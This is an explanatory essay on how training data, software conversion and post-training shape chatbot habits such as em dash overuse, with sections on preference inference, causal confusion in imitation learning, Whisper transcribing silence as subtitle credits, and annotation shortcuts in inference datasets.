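Freeburg traces chatbots' use of em dashes to Markdown, although em dashes are not part of its notation. Markdown uses hyphens to start list items and rows of hyphens to draw a line between sections, so dashes regularly mark boundaries between units of text. Freeburg argues that models learn this association from the large amount of Markdown in their training data. When a user asks for plain prose, the model drops headings and bullet points but keeps the em dash because it is also ordinary punctuation. Post-training then strengthens or weakens the tendency.

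To test this, Freeburg gave each model its essay topics again and told it to write flowing paragraphs without headings, bullet points, bold text or lists. The table gives the results per 1,000 words.

| Model | Formatting marks, free choice | Em dashes, free choice | Em dashes, no Markdown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.15 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
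| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 5.36 | 7.51 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.47 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6.03 | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o | 5.38 | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.06 | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The instruction removed almost all the formatting in every model, but GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 kept most of their em dashes, as Freeburg had predicted. This is weak support for the theory, because nearly any theory would predict that models keep using em dashes when the instruction doesn't mention them.

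Claude Opus 4.6 used 98% fewer em dashes after an instruction that didn't mention them. This goes against the idea that em dashes survive a ban on Markdown. It suggests that dashes and formatting are linked in this model, perhaps as parts of one "assistant" style that the request for flowing paragraphs turns off. The link is loose, though, because Opus used hardly any formatting to begin with, and GPT-4o Mini used about as much formatting as Claude Sonnet 4 but half as many dashes.

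Freeburg then tested four of the models with an explicit ban on em dashes. GPT-4.1 went from 11.51 em dashes per 1,000 words with no restriction to 8.20 without Markdown and 3.86 under the ban, and DeepSeek V3 went from 8.66 to 4.75 and then 1.57. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reached zero. In 5,000-word essays on only three topics, GPT-4.1's rate was 14.03 with no restriction and 6.97 under the ban. GPT-4.1 therefore kept using em dashes when told not to, but these results don't show why. The data are also noisy, since GPT-5.4's unrestricted rate was 1.43 in the first experiment and 0.75 in this one.

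The Markdown theory is also hard to refute because it can account for both a model that writes many em dashes (post-training amplified the Markdown habit) and one that writes none (post-training suppressed it). Freeburg acknowledges this and suggests testing a family of models trained on very little Markdown, which should have low dash rates even before post-training if the theory is right.

### Before and after post-training

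The most direct evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta publishes both as it stood after pretraining (the *base model*) and after post-training. Freeburg ran both versions on the same computer with ten essay topics. The base model wrote 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and the post-trained model wrote none.

The base model's rate comes from only four dashes in 8,186 words. If dashes occurred independently, that count would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.13 and 1.25 per 1,000 words. Dashes tend to cluster, so the real uncertainty is larger. Still, the base model is well below the human mean of 3.23, and its measured rate is also below Brewster's figure for Substack. Pretraining on a large amount of web text, including converted punctuation, did not make this model overuse em dashes, which is evidence against every explanation that relies on pretraining alone.

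The Llama comparison doesn't show what happened to GPT-4.1. Post-training lowered the em dash rate in Llama, and Freeburg claims that it raised the rate in other models. Checking that claim would require the base model of an assistant that uses many em dashes. Freeburg lists the lack of one among the study's limitations and says that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek have not made theirs public. But DeepSeek released the base version of V3 along with the chat version in December 2024, so researchers could repeat the comparison on a family whose assistant wrote 6.95 em dashes per 1,000 words.

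Freeburg also compares companies, arguing that if em dashes came from the training data, models with similar data should use them at similar rates, whereas the actual rates run from 0 to 10.62. But the companies keep most of their data secret, so outsiders don't know how similar it is. The change within OpenAI's models is perhaps better evidence. Their rate fell by 87% between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and it seems unlikely that OpenAI's collection of human writing lost most of its em dashes between the two.

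Freeburg counted only the em dash character, so the count may miss interruptions marked with other punctuation. Keleher found that Llama 4 Maverick, a newer Meta model, wrote no em dashes but used the shorter en dash with spaces around it 13 times, in the British style. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 17 times. Freeburg checked that the older Llama models were not using en dashes or double hyphens instead, but reports no such check for Gemini.

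### What users liked

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given the only explanation from someone in a position to know. In July 2025 he was a guest on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, recorded at OpenAI's headquarters according to Fortune (2025). Von asked why ChatGPT had "that hyphen thing". Altman replied that a team at OpenAI works out the model's personality, and that "a lot of users like em dashes, so we added more em dashes". He thought there were now too many and said OpenAI should fix it.

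Altman gave this answer offhand to a comedian. He didn't say how OpenAI added the dashes, when, or how it knew what users liked, and 99% Invisible isn't sure that he told the whole story. But he was describing his own company's decision, and the answer isn't especially flattering. It also fits the measurements, since companies could make different changes in post-training and reverse them in later models. Altman's "more" implies that ChatGPT already used some em dashes before OpenAI intervened, so the training data may also have contributed.

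The usual mathematical description of training on ratings shows how the two could combine. A *reward model*, which learns from people's ratings, gives each possible answer $y$ a score $r(y)$. Ideal training would then produce

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y)\;\propto\;p_{\text{pre}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the model's probability for the answer before this training and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose that dashes occur at random in the answers and that each one adds the same amount $s$ to the score. Training then multiplies the average number of dashes by $e^{s/\beta}$. To get from the human mean of 3.23 to GPT-4.1's 10.62, the multiplier has to be about 3.3. From the Llama base rate of 0.49 it would have to be about 22. If raters dislike dashes, $s$ is negative and the number falls, as it did in Llama.

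Real training only approximates this formula, but the formula suggests how software could have contributed. Training multiplies the pretrained model's probabilities, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so the pretrained model must already produce some em dashes. If software had never converted people's double hyphens into em dashes, a taste for interrupted sentences might have led to chatbots that overused double hyphens instead. Conversion would then have helped determine which character chatbots overuse, while people's ratings determined how often it appeared.

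It is less clear why people would rate dashes highly. Goedecke considers whether raters find them conversational, but says he doesn't know how anyone could prove it. Freeburg considers whether dashes sound smart, but objects that models don't keep using other marks of educated prose, such as semicolons, when told to stop, as they do with dashes. However, Freeburg's experiments didn't count semicolons. Raters also tend to prefer well-structured answers, and may have rewarded the overall style without caring about the dashes.

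Goedecke tested whether the em dashes could come from the raters' local English. OpenAI hired many raters in countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, and the English used there may explain why chatbots use "delve" so often. In a collection of Nigerian English, he found that em dashes equalled 0.022% of the word count, less than a tenth of the general rate in the punctuation study. The two figures come from different collections and perhaps different ways of counting, but the gap is large. A local habit of writing em dashes is therefore an unlikely cause, though the raters might still have liked reading them.

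Altman's remark covers only OpenAI. Anthropic's and DeepSeek's models used nearly as many dashes, and no one at either company has given a comparable explanation. Their raters may have had similar tastes. Their models may also have trained on text written by ChatGPT, either deliberately or because there was so much of it on the web, although Goedecke doubts that this explains much of the pattern in the Chinese models. Em dashes have also become more common in new writing, as Czuma found for medical preprints and Brewster for Substack, so a base model trained on recent text could have a higher rate than Llama 3.1 for that reason alone.

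### OpenAI's change of November 2025

On 14 November 2025 Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would now avoid em dashes if users told it to in their *custom instructions*, a setting that applies to all of a user's chats. He called the change a "small-but-happy win" in the post, which Digital Trends reproduces. OpenAI confirmed the change on Threads, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence*. The company had launched GPT-5.1 on 12 November, promising in *GPT‑5.1* (2025) that the Instant version would follow instructions better.

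The announcement was about whether ChatGPT obeys a request, not how many dashes it uses without one. But the default rate also seems to have fallen. In Keleher's sample, dashes made up 0.182% of GPT-4.1's output and 0.134% of GPT-5's, compared with 0.071% for GPT-5.5 and 0.043% for GPT-5.4-mini. Claude Opus 4.7 was closer to GPT-5, at 0.123%. Keleher doesn't say what the percentages are a share of, so they can't be compared with Freeburg's rates. The whole test cost $2.68 and used five prompts, which Keleher chose because they were likely to produce dashes. Neither Keleher's count nor Freeburg's includes models released since mid-2026.

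The fall in em dash use is consistent with Altman's statement that OpenAI should fix the problem, and it shows that a company can change the habit within a few versions. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's post-training caused the habit, because post-training could also suppress a tendency that came from the training data.

### A training run that would settle it

Blogging software offers an unusually clean way to separate conversion from the other causes, because it stores what the author typed as well as producing the published page. A large blog host could supply the same posts in both forms. Researchers would train two models from scratch, one on each form, with identical settings and the posts in the same order, so that only the punctuation differed. They would then count the interruptions in each model's output, whether written with an em dash, an en dash or hyphens.

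If Goedecke is right, the two models will interrupt their sentences equally often and differ only in spelling. If the model trained on the published pages does so noticeably more often, conversion also affects frequency. The researchers should repeat the count at several temperatures because of the pooling effect described above.

The second half of the experiment would test whether raters' taste for dashes causes the increase. Two copies of each model would be post-trained on ratings of pairs of answers. Raters would compare ordinary answers for one copy, and pairs with equal numbers of dashes for the other, so that the second set of ratings could not favour the answer with more dashes. If dashes multiplied only in the first copy, the raters' preference for them would be the cause. If they multiplied in both, the more likely cause would be a broader style that raters reward and that happens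 to include dashes. The same method would work for Goedecke's theory, by replacing the old books in one model's training data with other text of similar quality, and for Freeburg's, by replacing the Markdown pages.

OpenAI could answer much of the question about its own chatbots without training anything. If it still has the base model behind GPT-4.1, it could have that model write Freeburg's essays and count the em dashes. A rate near 10 per 1,000 words would suggest that the dashes come from the pretraining data, while a rate nearer to Llama's 0.49 would mean that OpenAI added nearly all of them after pretraining.

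## Why can a learner not read intention off the text?

The experiment on blog posts relies on a host that keeps both what its writers typed and what it published. In ordinary training, a model gets only the published text and would have to infer from it which dashes the writers typed themselves. This is impossible with any amount of text if it all comes from one website that converts hyphens to dashes. It may be possible with text from many websites, but only under assumptions about who writes on them.

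### Choice and channel

Let $z$ stand for what a writer chose to put down and $x$ for the record that the model trains on. Between them lies the *channel* $c$, which is everything that acts on the text along the way, such as a phone's punctuation settings, blogging software, a crawler and a filter. The probability of a given record is then

$$p(x)=\sum_{z}\sum_{c} p(z)\,p(c\mid z)\,p(x\mid z,c).$$

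Here $p(z)$ is how often writers make choice $z$, $p(c\mid z)$ is how often text with that choice goes through channel $c$, and $p(x\mid z,c)$ is the probability that the channel turns the choice into record $x$. For a program with fixed rules, such as WordPress's `wptexturize`, $p(x\mid z,c)$ is always 0 or 1.

If $q(x)$ is the model's own probability for a record, the average loss in pretraining is

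$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x).$$

Neither $z$ nor $c$ appears in the loss, which depends on writers and software only through the total $p(x)$. Suppose two accounts of the text differ on what people typed and what software did, but add up to the same $p(x)$. A model built on either account gets exactly the same loss, and so does a model of $p(x)$ with no account of writers or software. Statisticians would say $p(z)$ is not *identifiable* from these records, because even an unlimited supply of them would not determine it.

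### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose a website converts double hyphens to em dashes, and its text contains 1,000 sentence breaks. In world A, writers type an em dash at 200 of them and use commas or parentheses at the rest. In world B, they type an em dash at only 20 and a double hyphen at another 180, and the website converts the double hyphens.

The published pages have 200 em dashes and no double hyphens in both worlds. A model does best by giving the em dash a probability of 20%. If each break counts as either an em dash or something else, the average loss is $-0.2\ln 0.2-0.8\ln 0.8\approx 0.50$ in both worlds. A million breaks would contain 200,000 em dashes in either world, and the loss would still be 0.50.

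The difference matters when the model does something other than continue pages from that website. Suppose it proofreads a draft that contains double hyphens. In world A hardly anyone types them, so replacing them makes the draft match usual practice. In world B nine out of ten dashes were typed as double hyphens, so the model would be correcting the usual practice.

Now add 1,000 breaks from a second website, which converts nothing.

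| | Converting website | Plain website |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 200 em dashes | 200 em dashes |
| World B | 200 em dashes | 20 em dashes, 180 double hyphens |

The two worlds now produce different records, and a model has to learn different frequencies to do well in each.

This only works if the same kind of people write on both websites. It would fail in a world C where the writers on the converting website really do type 200 em dashes, while the plain website is a programmers' forum whose members type 20 em dashes and 180 double hyphens. The records from both websites would be identical to those in world B. In the formula, world C differs from world B in $p(c\mid z)$, because people who type em dashes have gathered on the website that also produces them automatically. This probably happens in practice, since a person who cares about typography may well choose blogging software with good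 typography.

Comparing two versions of the same text avoids the problem because the writer is the same, but one version has to be unaltered. PubMed and Crossref often hold the same abstract with different punctuation. Comparing those doesn't help, because PubMed turns every dash into a hyphen, whether or not the author typed the dash. A better case is a programmer who keeps a blog's Markdown files in public on GitHub and publishes web pages from them. A crawler that collected both would have the hyphens the programmer typed and the characters the software replaced them with.

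### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this doesn't work for the closely related problem of inferring what people want from what they do.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two mathematical objects. A *reward function* $R$ scores every action in every situation, and represents what the person wants. A *planner* $p$ turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer who knows the behaviour, $\pi$, looks for a planner and a reward function such that $p(R)=\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann make this task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

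Even so, three absurd explanations always fit. Take a typist who always types two hyphens for a dash.

- *The rational planner* always picks the action with the highest immediate score, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else. On this account, the typist wants to type two hyphens and succeeds.
- *The anti-rational planner* always picks the action with the lowest score, and the reward function has the opposite sign. The typist hates typing two hyphens and gets it wrong every time.
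- *The indifferent planner* produces the same behaviour whatever the scores are, and the scores are all zero. The typist wants nothing at all and types two hyphens anyway.

The behaviour fits all four accounts, including the one a sensible observer would choose, that the typist wants a long dash, can't find one on the keyboard and uses the usual substitute. The indifferent planner fits any reward function because it ignores the scores. So even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour can't rule out any set of wants.

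Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Adding one step to any such program, which applies the planner to the reward function, makes it produce the behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each of the three absurd explanations consists of that description and a few extra instructions, so it is nearly as short as an explanation can be. A preference for short programs therefore can't clearly rule them out. It also does little to distinguish an explanation from the one that reverses both the planner and the reward function, which fits the same behaviour and is only slightly longer. For example, a person who wants something and pursues it competently is about as simple to describe as one who wants the exact opposite and always fails.

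Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any programming language that can express these few operations briefly. They also believe that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, so that simplicity would favour the wrong answer, but they call this a conjecture. They argue for it on the grounds that human biases are intricate, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple formula for separating wants from mistakes. As an example of an intricate bias, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of a person would have to include such details.

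A good objection to the conjecture is that the sensible explanation can be very long and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If people do pursue wants by imperfect planning, the shortest description of what they do may well include those wants, and the absurd explanations would only restate that description with something added. Absurd explanations are possible in physics too. A physicist could propose that the universe began empty and that the laws of nature simply list everything that has happened since, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. Still, an advantage of a few instructions could depend on the choice of programming language, so it seems a poor basis for deciding whether somebody wants a thing or its opposite.

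People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could have learned these from behaviour alone. Their example is a poker player called Alice, who has a very strong hand and must decide whether to match Bob's bet. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob is playing as if he has it. She matches the bet, which could serve either of two opposite wants. She may want to win his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and trust his confident manner.

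Inferring what someone wants from their behaviour can become much easier with a suitable assumption about how they plan. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an agent must decide whether to pass a dangerous hole to reach a reward. A rational agent avoids the hole wherever the larger reward lies, so its moves reveal nothing about what it values. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals its preference to an observer who knows it is an optimist. The assumption doesn't have to be perfect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how far people's behaviour may depart from several standard models before those models lead to wrong conclusions about what people want.

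Armstrong and Mindermann's problem has nearly the same form as the one about dashes. They write the probability of a behaviour given a reward function as

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p} P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p),$$

and point out that this is undefined until somebody supplies $P(p)$, the probability of each planner. The planner has the place that the channel has in the sum for $p(x)$.

But their planner can be anything, whereas punctuation software is limited. `wptexturize` can't turn a comma into an em dash, and we can rule out the equivalent of the indifferent planner, a version of WordPress that ignores what the blogger types and publishes something else. Knowing what people are likely to choose also helps with some artefacts. Hardly anyone would deliberately curl the apostrophe in `'Twas` backwards, so software is the likelier cause. None of this separates world A from world B, though, because both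 have ordinary software and writers who want ordinary things.

### The brake light

Worlds A and B differ in something that the record leaves out. A learner can also go wrong when the record contains everything it needs, by relying on the wrong part of it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two models that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One gets a view of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same view with the dashboard covered.

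Both models predict the driver's actions well on the recordings, but the one that can see the dashboard drives worse because of the extra information. It learns to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on. This rule works on the recordings, where the driver's braking turns the light on, but it is useless on the road, where the light stays off until the model itself brakes. The model with the dashboard covered has to respond to the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

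The brake light is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues found the same effect in experiments. They trained models on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, and added the expert's previous action to the models' input. In the games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, models given the number predicted the expert's moves better than those without it, even on recordings not used in training, but scored lower when they played.

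They also cite results from an earlier driving study by Wang and others, set in a realistic-looking video game, in which only some of the models received the car's recent path.

| | With the recent path | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prediction error on held-back driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

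The models that received the path predicted human driving better but drove a little over half as far. The collision counts are less reliable, with spreads of ±5.72 and ±2.55.

More elaborate kinds of imitation can have the same weakness. In *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022) tested GAIL, a method that compares the learner's whole runs with the expert's instead of copying one action at a time. On a simulated hopping robot, GAIL scored 3,506, close to the expert's 3,570, but it scored only 579 when its inputs included the previous action. De Haan and colleagues got better results with GAIL on the same robot, after about 1,500 practice runs, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the set-up.

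De Haan and colleagues' solution is to train a single network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then run experiments to find which subset is right. The first method lets the network act with different subsets and keeps the ones that earn the most reward. The second finds situations in which the subsets lead to different actions and asks the expert what to do there. Both methods identified the true causes in the two simulated control tasks. In Atari, the first method repaired most of the damage, but the second did not work. De Haan and colleagues suspect that this is because agreement with the expert is a poor substitute for the game score.

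Their method also needs a separate input for each possible cause, such as one number describing the light and another describing the pedestrian. When they mixed the inputs of one control task together, the results got worse. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) is a later attempt to remove this requirement.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that such failures happen but dispute the explanation. A *confounder* is an unrecorded cause that affects two recorded things and so makes one seem to explain the other. They point out that the learner in de Haan and colleagues' experiments can see everything that influenced the expert, so there is no confounder. Plain imitation would get the right answer if it had unlimited recordings covering every situation. It fails because the learner's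 own mistakes lead it into situations the expert rarely met, where the cue it relies on no longer works. They concede that if there were a confounder, imitation would go wrong even with unlimited data.

Both kinds of failure can affect dashes. Lamba suggests that one dash in a chatbot's answer makes the next more likely. This would resemble the brake light case, since the model would be responding to its own earlier output, and more varied training text could fix it. The conversion of hyphens is an unrecorded cause, so more text from the same converting website would not help. Repairs are also harder for text, because the equivalent of asking the expert is asking writers what they typed, which nobody can do for an archive of old web pages.

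### A pilot in the wind

In research on imitation, the closest match to the hyphens is a pilot flying a small drone on a windy day. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies recordings in which something alters the expert's action before it is recorded. The pilot intends one heading, the wind pushes the drone onto another, and the recording shows only the actual heading. In another example, a person and a computer control a machine together. The person intends one action, the computer helps, and the recording shows what the machine did. Word's conversion of hyphens fits that description almost exactly.

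Wind would do little harm if each gust were brief and unrelated to the last, because its effects would average out. The trouble comes from gusts that last. Suppose the pilot tries to follow a straight line and at every step steers back by 40% of the distance to it. Each gust blows for two steps. If $s_t$ is the drone's distance from the line and $u_t$ is a gust that starts at step $t$, the recorded sideways movement is

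$$a_t=-0.4\,s_t+u_t+u_{t-1},$$

and the next position is $s_{t+1}=s_t+a_t$. The gust $u_{t-1}$ is still pushing the drone at step $t$. It also pushed the drone one step earlier, so it has already affected $s_t$. The drone therefore tends to be on the left when the wind is still pushing it left.

A learner that predicts the recorded movement from the position will attribute some of this push to the pilot. If the gusts are independent and have variance 1, the position has variance 5 and its covariance with the lingering gust is 1. The learner's estimate is $-0.4+1/5=-0.2$, so it steers back half as firmly as the pilot does, and more recordings from windy days do not correct this.

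Swamy and colleagues correct this with an *instrumental variable*, a technique from economics. An instrument must be independent of the hidden disturbance, influence the recorded input, and influence the outcome only through that input. They use the drone's previous position, $s_{t-1}$, which predates the lingering gust and affects the drone's current position. The previous position has a covariance of $-1.6$ with the recorded movement and 4 with the current position. Dividing the first by the second gives $-0.4$, which is the pilot's actual rule.

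They turn this idea into two methods for more complicated tasks. DoubIL first trains an ordinary imitator and runs it in a simulator to produce new positions, then trains a second imitator on those positions and the recorded actions. The new positions reflect new gusts, unrelated to those in the recording. ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains the imitator against an opposing model that tries to predict the imitator's errors from the previous position, until the errors are no longer predictable.

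In simulations of a lunar lander and two walking robots, both methods recovered the expert's behaviour better than plain imitation, and with enough data the robots nearly matched the expert. But Swamy and colleagues added the noise themselves, so it fitted the methods' assumptions. They also show that the difference between a plain imitator and a corrected one can be used to estimate the disturbance in each situation. A large difference suggests that something unrecorded has affected the data.

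The method has two limits that matter for text. First, the disturbance has to be additive, like a push on the drone. Without that assumption, an instrument generally gives only upper and lower bounds on the answer. Second, the longer a disturbance lasts, the further back the learner has to look for an instrument, until the old position is a poor predictor of the current one. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to disturbances that affect several steps and includes a test for whether a proposed instrument is valid.

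Punctuation software violates both assumptions because it replaces characters instead of adding something to them, and it never stops. WordPress has converted every sentence of kvibber's posts since 2003, so earlier sentences can't serve as an instrument for later ones.

A software update might work better as an instrument. iPhone owners who got Smart Punctuation by letting their phones update to iOS 11 did not time the update to suit their taste in dashes, so a researcher could compare what the same people posted just before and just after it. In world A the update would change nothing, because those people already typed em dashes. In world B their double hyphens would turn into em dashes almost immediately. The comparison would have to cover a short period, because people who see em dashes on their screens may come to like them, as kvibber did, and use them more. The update would then affect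 the text through people's habits as well as through the conversion, which violates the condition that an instrument affects the outcome through only one route.

Kvibber's change of mind also bears on what a model should copy. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes hidden influences that the expert can see, which are extra information behind a deliberate action, from those the expert can't see, which only contaminate the record. A blogger who doesn't know about the conversion is like the pilot in the wind. But a blogger who types two hyphens to get a dash is using the software as a tool, so a model that learns to write the dash has arguably learned what the blogger meant.

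Sometimes a learner does best by ignoring the misleading part of the record. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a simulated four-legged robot in a windy maze, with a compass that the wind disturbs. Learners that relied on the compass steered into walls when the wind changed. Methods that ignored the compass learned to navigate by the robot's position, joints and speed. For a language model, this would mean learning when writers interrupt a sentence without learning which character marks the interruption. That is hard for a system whose task is to predict the next character or word.

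### What the wider web adds

Real training data is much more varied than the pages of one converting website. It contains blog posts with converted punctuation, code comments with typed hyphens, and posts from before their hosts installed conversion software. It also contains text about the software, including Microsoft's help pages, the code of `wptexturize`, and people's complaints about autocorrect. A large model trained on all this may have enough evidence to work out that many published em dashes began as hyphens.

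This is a strong reply to the claim that a language model *cannot* know the difference. The proof that worlds A and B are indistinguishable applies only where they produce the same records, and they would produce different records across the whole web. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't show that it's impossible either, because the theorem allows any planner, whereas a model can learn from published code what a real converter does.

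Even if a model could in principle learn which features of a text the writer intended, it may not do so in practice. Web pages rarely mention which software altered their punctuation, and extraction programs remove much of the page code that might have identified it. The best evidence would be two versions of one text that differ only in their dashes, but a program that removes near-duplicates would discard one of them. Labelling text with its source would help, but developers would have to do this when they prepare the data.

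The documentation gives the rules of conversion but not how often they applied. Even with the exact rule for how WordPress converts two hyphens, a model can't infer whether the writers behind 200 em dashes typed 180 of them as hyphens or none. It has to estimate this from unconverted text, such as code comments, but the people who write those are probably not typical of the people who write blogs, which is the same problem as in world C.

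Low prediction error doesn't require the model to connect the two spellings either. It can learn as separate facts that blogs have em dashes and code comments have double hyphens, and predict both well. Learning that one turns into the other reduces prediction error only on text that shows both forms together, such as a help page with examples. Language models do learn many facts from a few pages of this kind. A chatbot that correctly explains what an early WordPress blogger typed has learned about the conversion, though it may still treat the blogger's hyphens as a mistake when it proofreads.

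## What other artefacts have models learned?

The em dash is hard to trace because people also type it on purpose. Other ways of producing data leave artefacts whose origin is easier to guess because they look out of place in a model's output, such as a subtitler's credit in a transcript of silence.

### Subtitle credits over silence

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text program trained on 680,000 hours of audio. It transcribes clear speech very accurately, but it often produces text even when nobody is speaking.

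In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran the speech recognition model Whisper on 301,317 recordings of animals, machines, natural sounds, artificial noise and silence, after removing every file whose labels suggested voices or music. Whisper wrote words for 40.3% of the recordings, often the same few phrases. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of the invented transcripts and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%. About 560 read "subtitles by the amara org community", a reference to Amara, a website where people subtitle online videos.

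Barański and colleagues infer from these phrases that Whisper was trained on video transcripts. The phrases could have come from subtitle files, which may include a credit or a message to viewers as well as the speaker's words. The subtitler puts these additions where nobody is talking, so a program that matches each stretch of sound to the subtitles on screen would match silence to them. "Thanks for watching" is weaker evidence of this than a subtitle credit, because presenters do say it, but hardly anyone reads out a credit.

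Still, no one outside OpenAI has checked Whisper's training data. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) cite press reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos for training GPT-4. Those reports describe how Whisper's output was used and don't show what Whisper itself was trained on.

Koenecke and colleagues took 13,140 short segments from recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran each segment through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023, looked for places where the two transcripts differed and contained extra words, and checked these by hand. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented text, and 38% of those included something harmful, such as violence or a made-up medical condition. When one participant retelling Cinderella trailed off after "Cinderella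 danced with the prince and...", Whisper added "Thank you for watching!"

This artefact of how people subtitle videos appeared more often in transcripts of people with aphasia (1.7% of segments, compared with 1.2% for other speakers), probably because they pause more. Silence or background noise took up 41% of their recordings and 15% of other speakers'.

The 1.4% figure probably undercounts invented subtitle phrases in particular. As Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge, the method misses any invention that came out the same both times, and stock phrases are the most likely to repeat. Whisper later improved, though, and by December 2023 it still invented text in only 12 of the 187 segments where it had done so before.

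Koenecke and colleagues ran those 187 segments through services from five other companies, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had picked the segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favoured the other services. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four other speech models wrote text for between 25% and 36% of a set of noise recordings, so transcribing noise as words seems to be a common problem. The training records would explain why Whisper's inventions so often sound like the end of a video.

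Engineers can reduce the problem without knowing its cause. Barański and colleagues deleted repeated phrases and anything on a list of phrases that Whisper often invents. They had to leave "thank you" off the list because people do say it in real recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) altered the model's internal signals while it ran. This cut the share of recordings without speech for which Whisper produced text from 86.9% to 27.3%.

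*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that the habit could also spread, because developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts. But *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites a finding that one of those models, Distil-Whisper, invents less text on long recordings than Whisper does.

Whisper does reproduce the pattern where its cause is absent, inserting thanks to viewers in transcripts of interviews that had no viewers. But there is no sign that it treats the pattern as a norm. It only transcribes, so it has no occasion to correct someone whose transcript lacks a credit, and telling it where the credits came from would have no effect.

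### Answering from half the question

People in a hurry can leave artefacts too. *Natural language inference* is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build a large collection of examples called SNLI, researchers showed paid workers a sentence (the *premise*) and asked them to write three more (the *hypotheses*). One had to be definitely true given the premise, one possibly true and one definitely false. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock, the workers wrote:

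- *True:* "There are at least three people on a loading dock."
- *Possible:* "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family."
- *False:* "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

Labelling a hypothesis should require seeing its premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) tested this by training a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs in each hypothesis. The classifier chose the right label 67% of the time, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied texts, the classifier scored about 53%.

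It could do this because the workers found quick ways to write each kind of sentence. The easiest way to write a false sentence was to add "no", "nobody" or "never", or to say that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For a true sentence, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or deleted words. For a possible sentence, they added a reason or an adjective, so these sentences tended to be longer. The instructions may have encouraged this. Their sample premise had two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers were that there were animals outdoors (true), that some puppies were running to catch a stick (possible), and that the pets were on a couch (false).

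More capable models, which did receive the premise, had also learned these shortcuts. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 93.4% on the sentences that the simple classifier had labelled correctly and 72.7% on the rest. Since 72.7% is well above chance, the model had learned something about inference, but less than its overall score suggested.

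Deleting the easy examples can create a new artefact. If someone removes every false hypothesis that contains "no", the word remains only in true and possible ones, and a model will learn that "no" means a sentence is *not* a contradiction. Some of the shortcuts also reflect valid inferences, such as that a dog is an animal.

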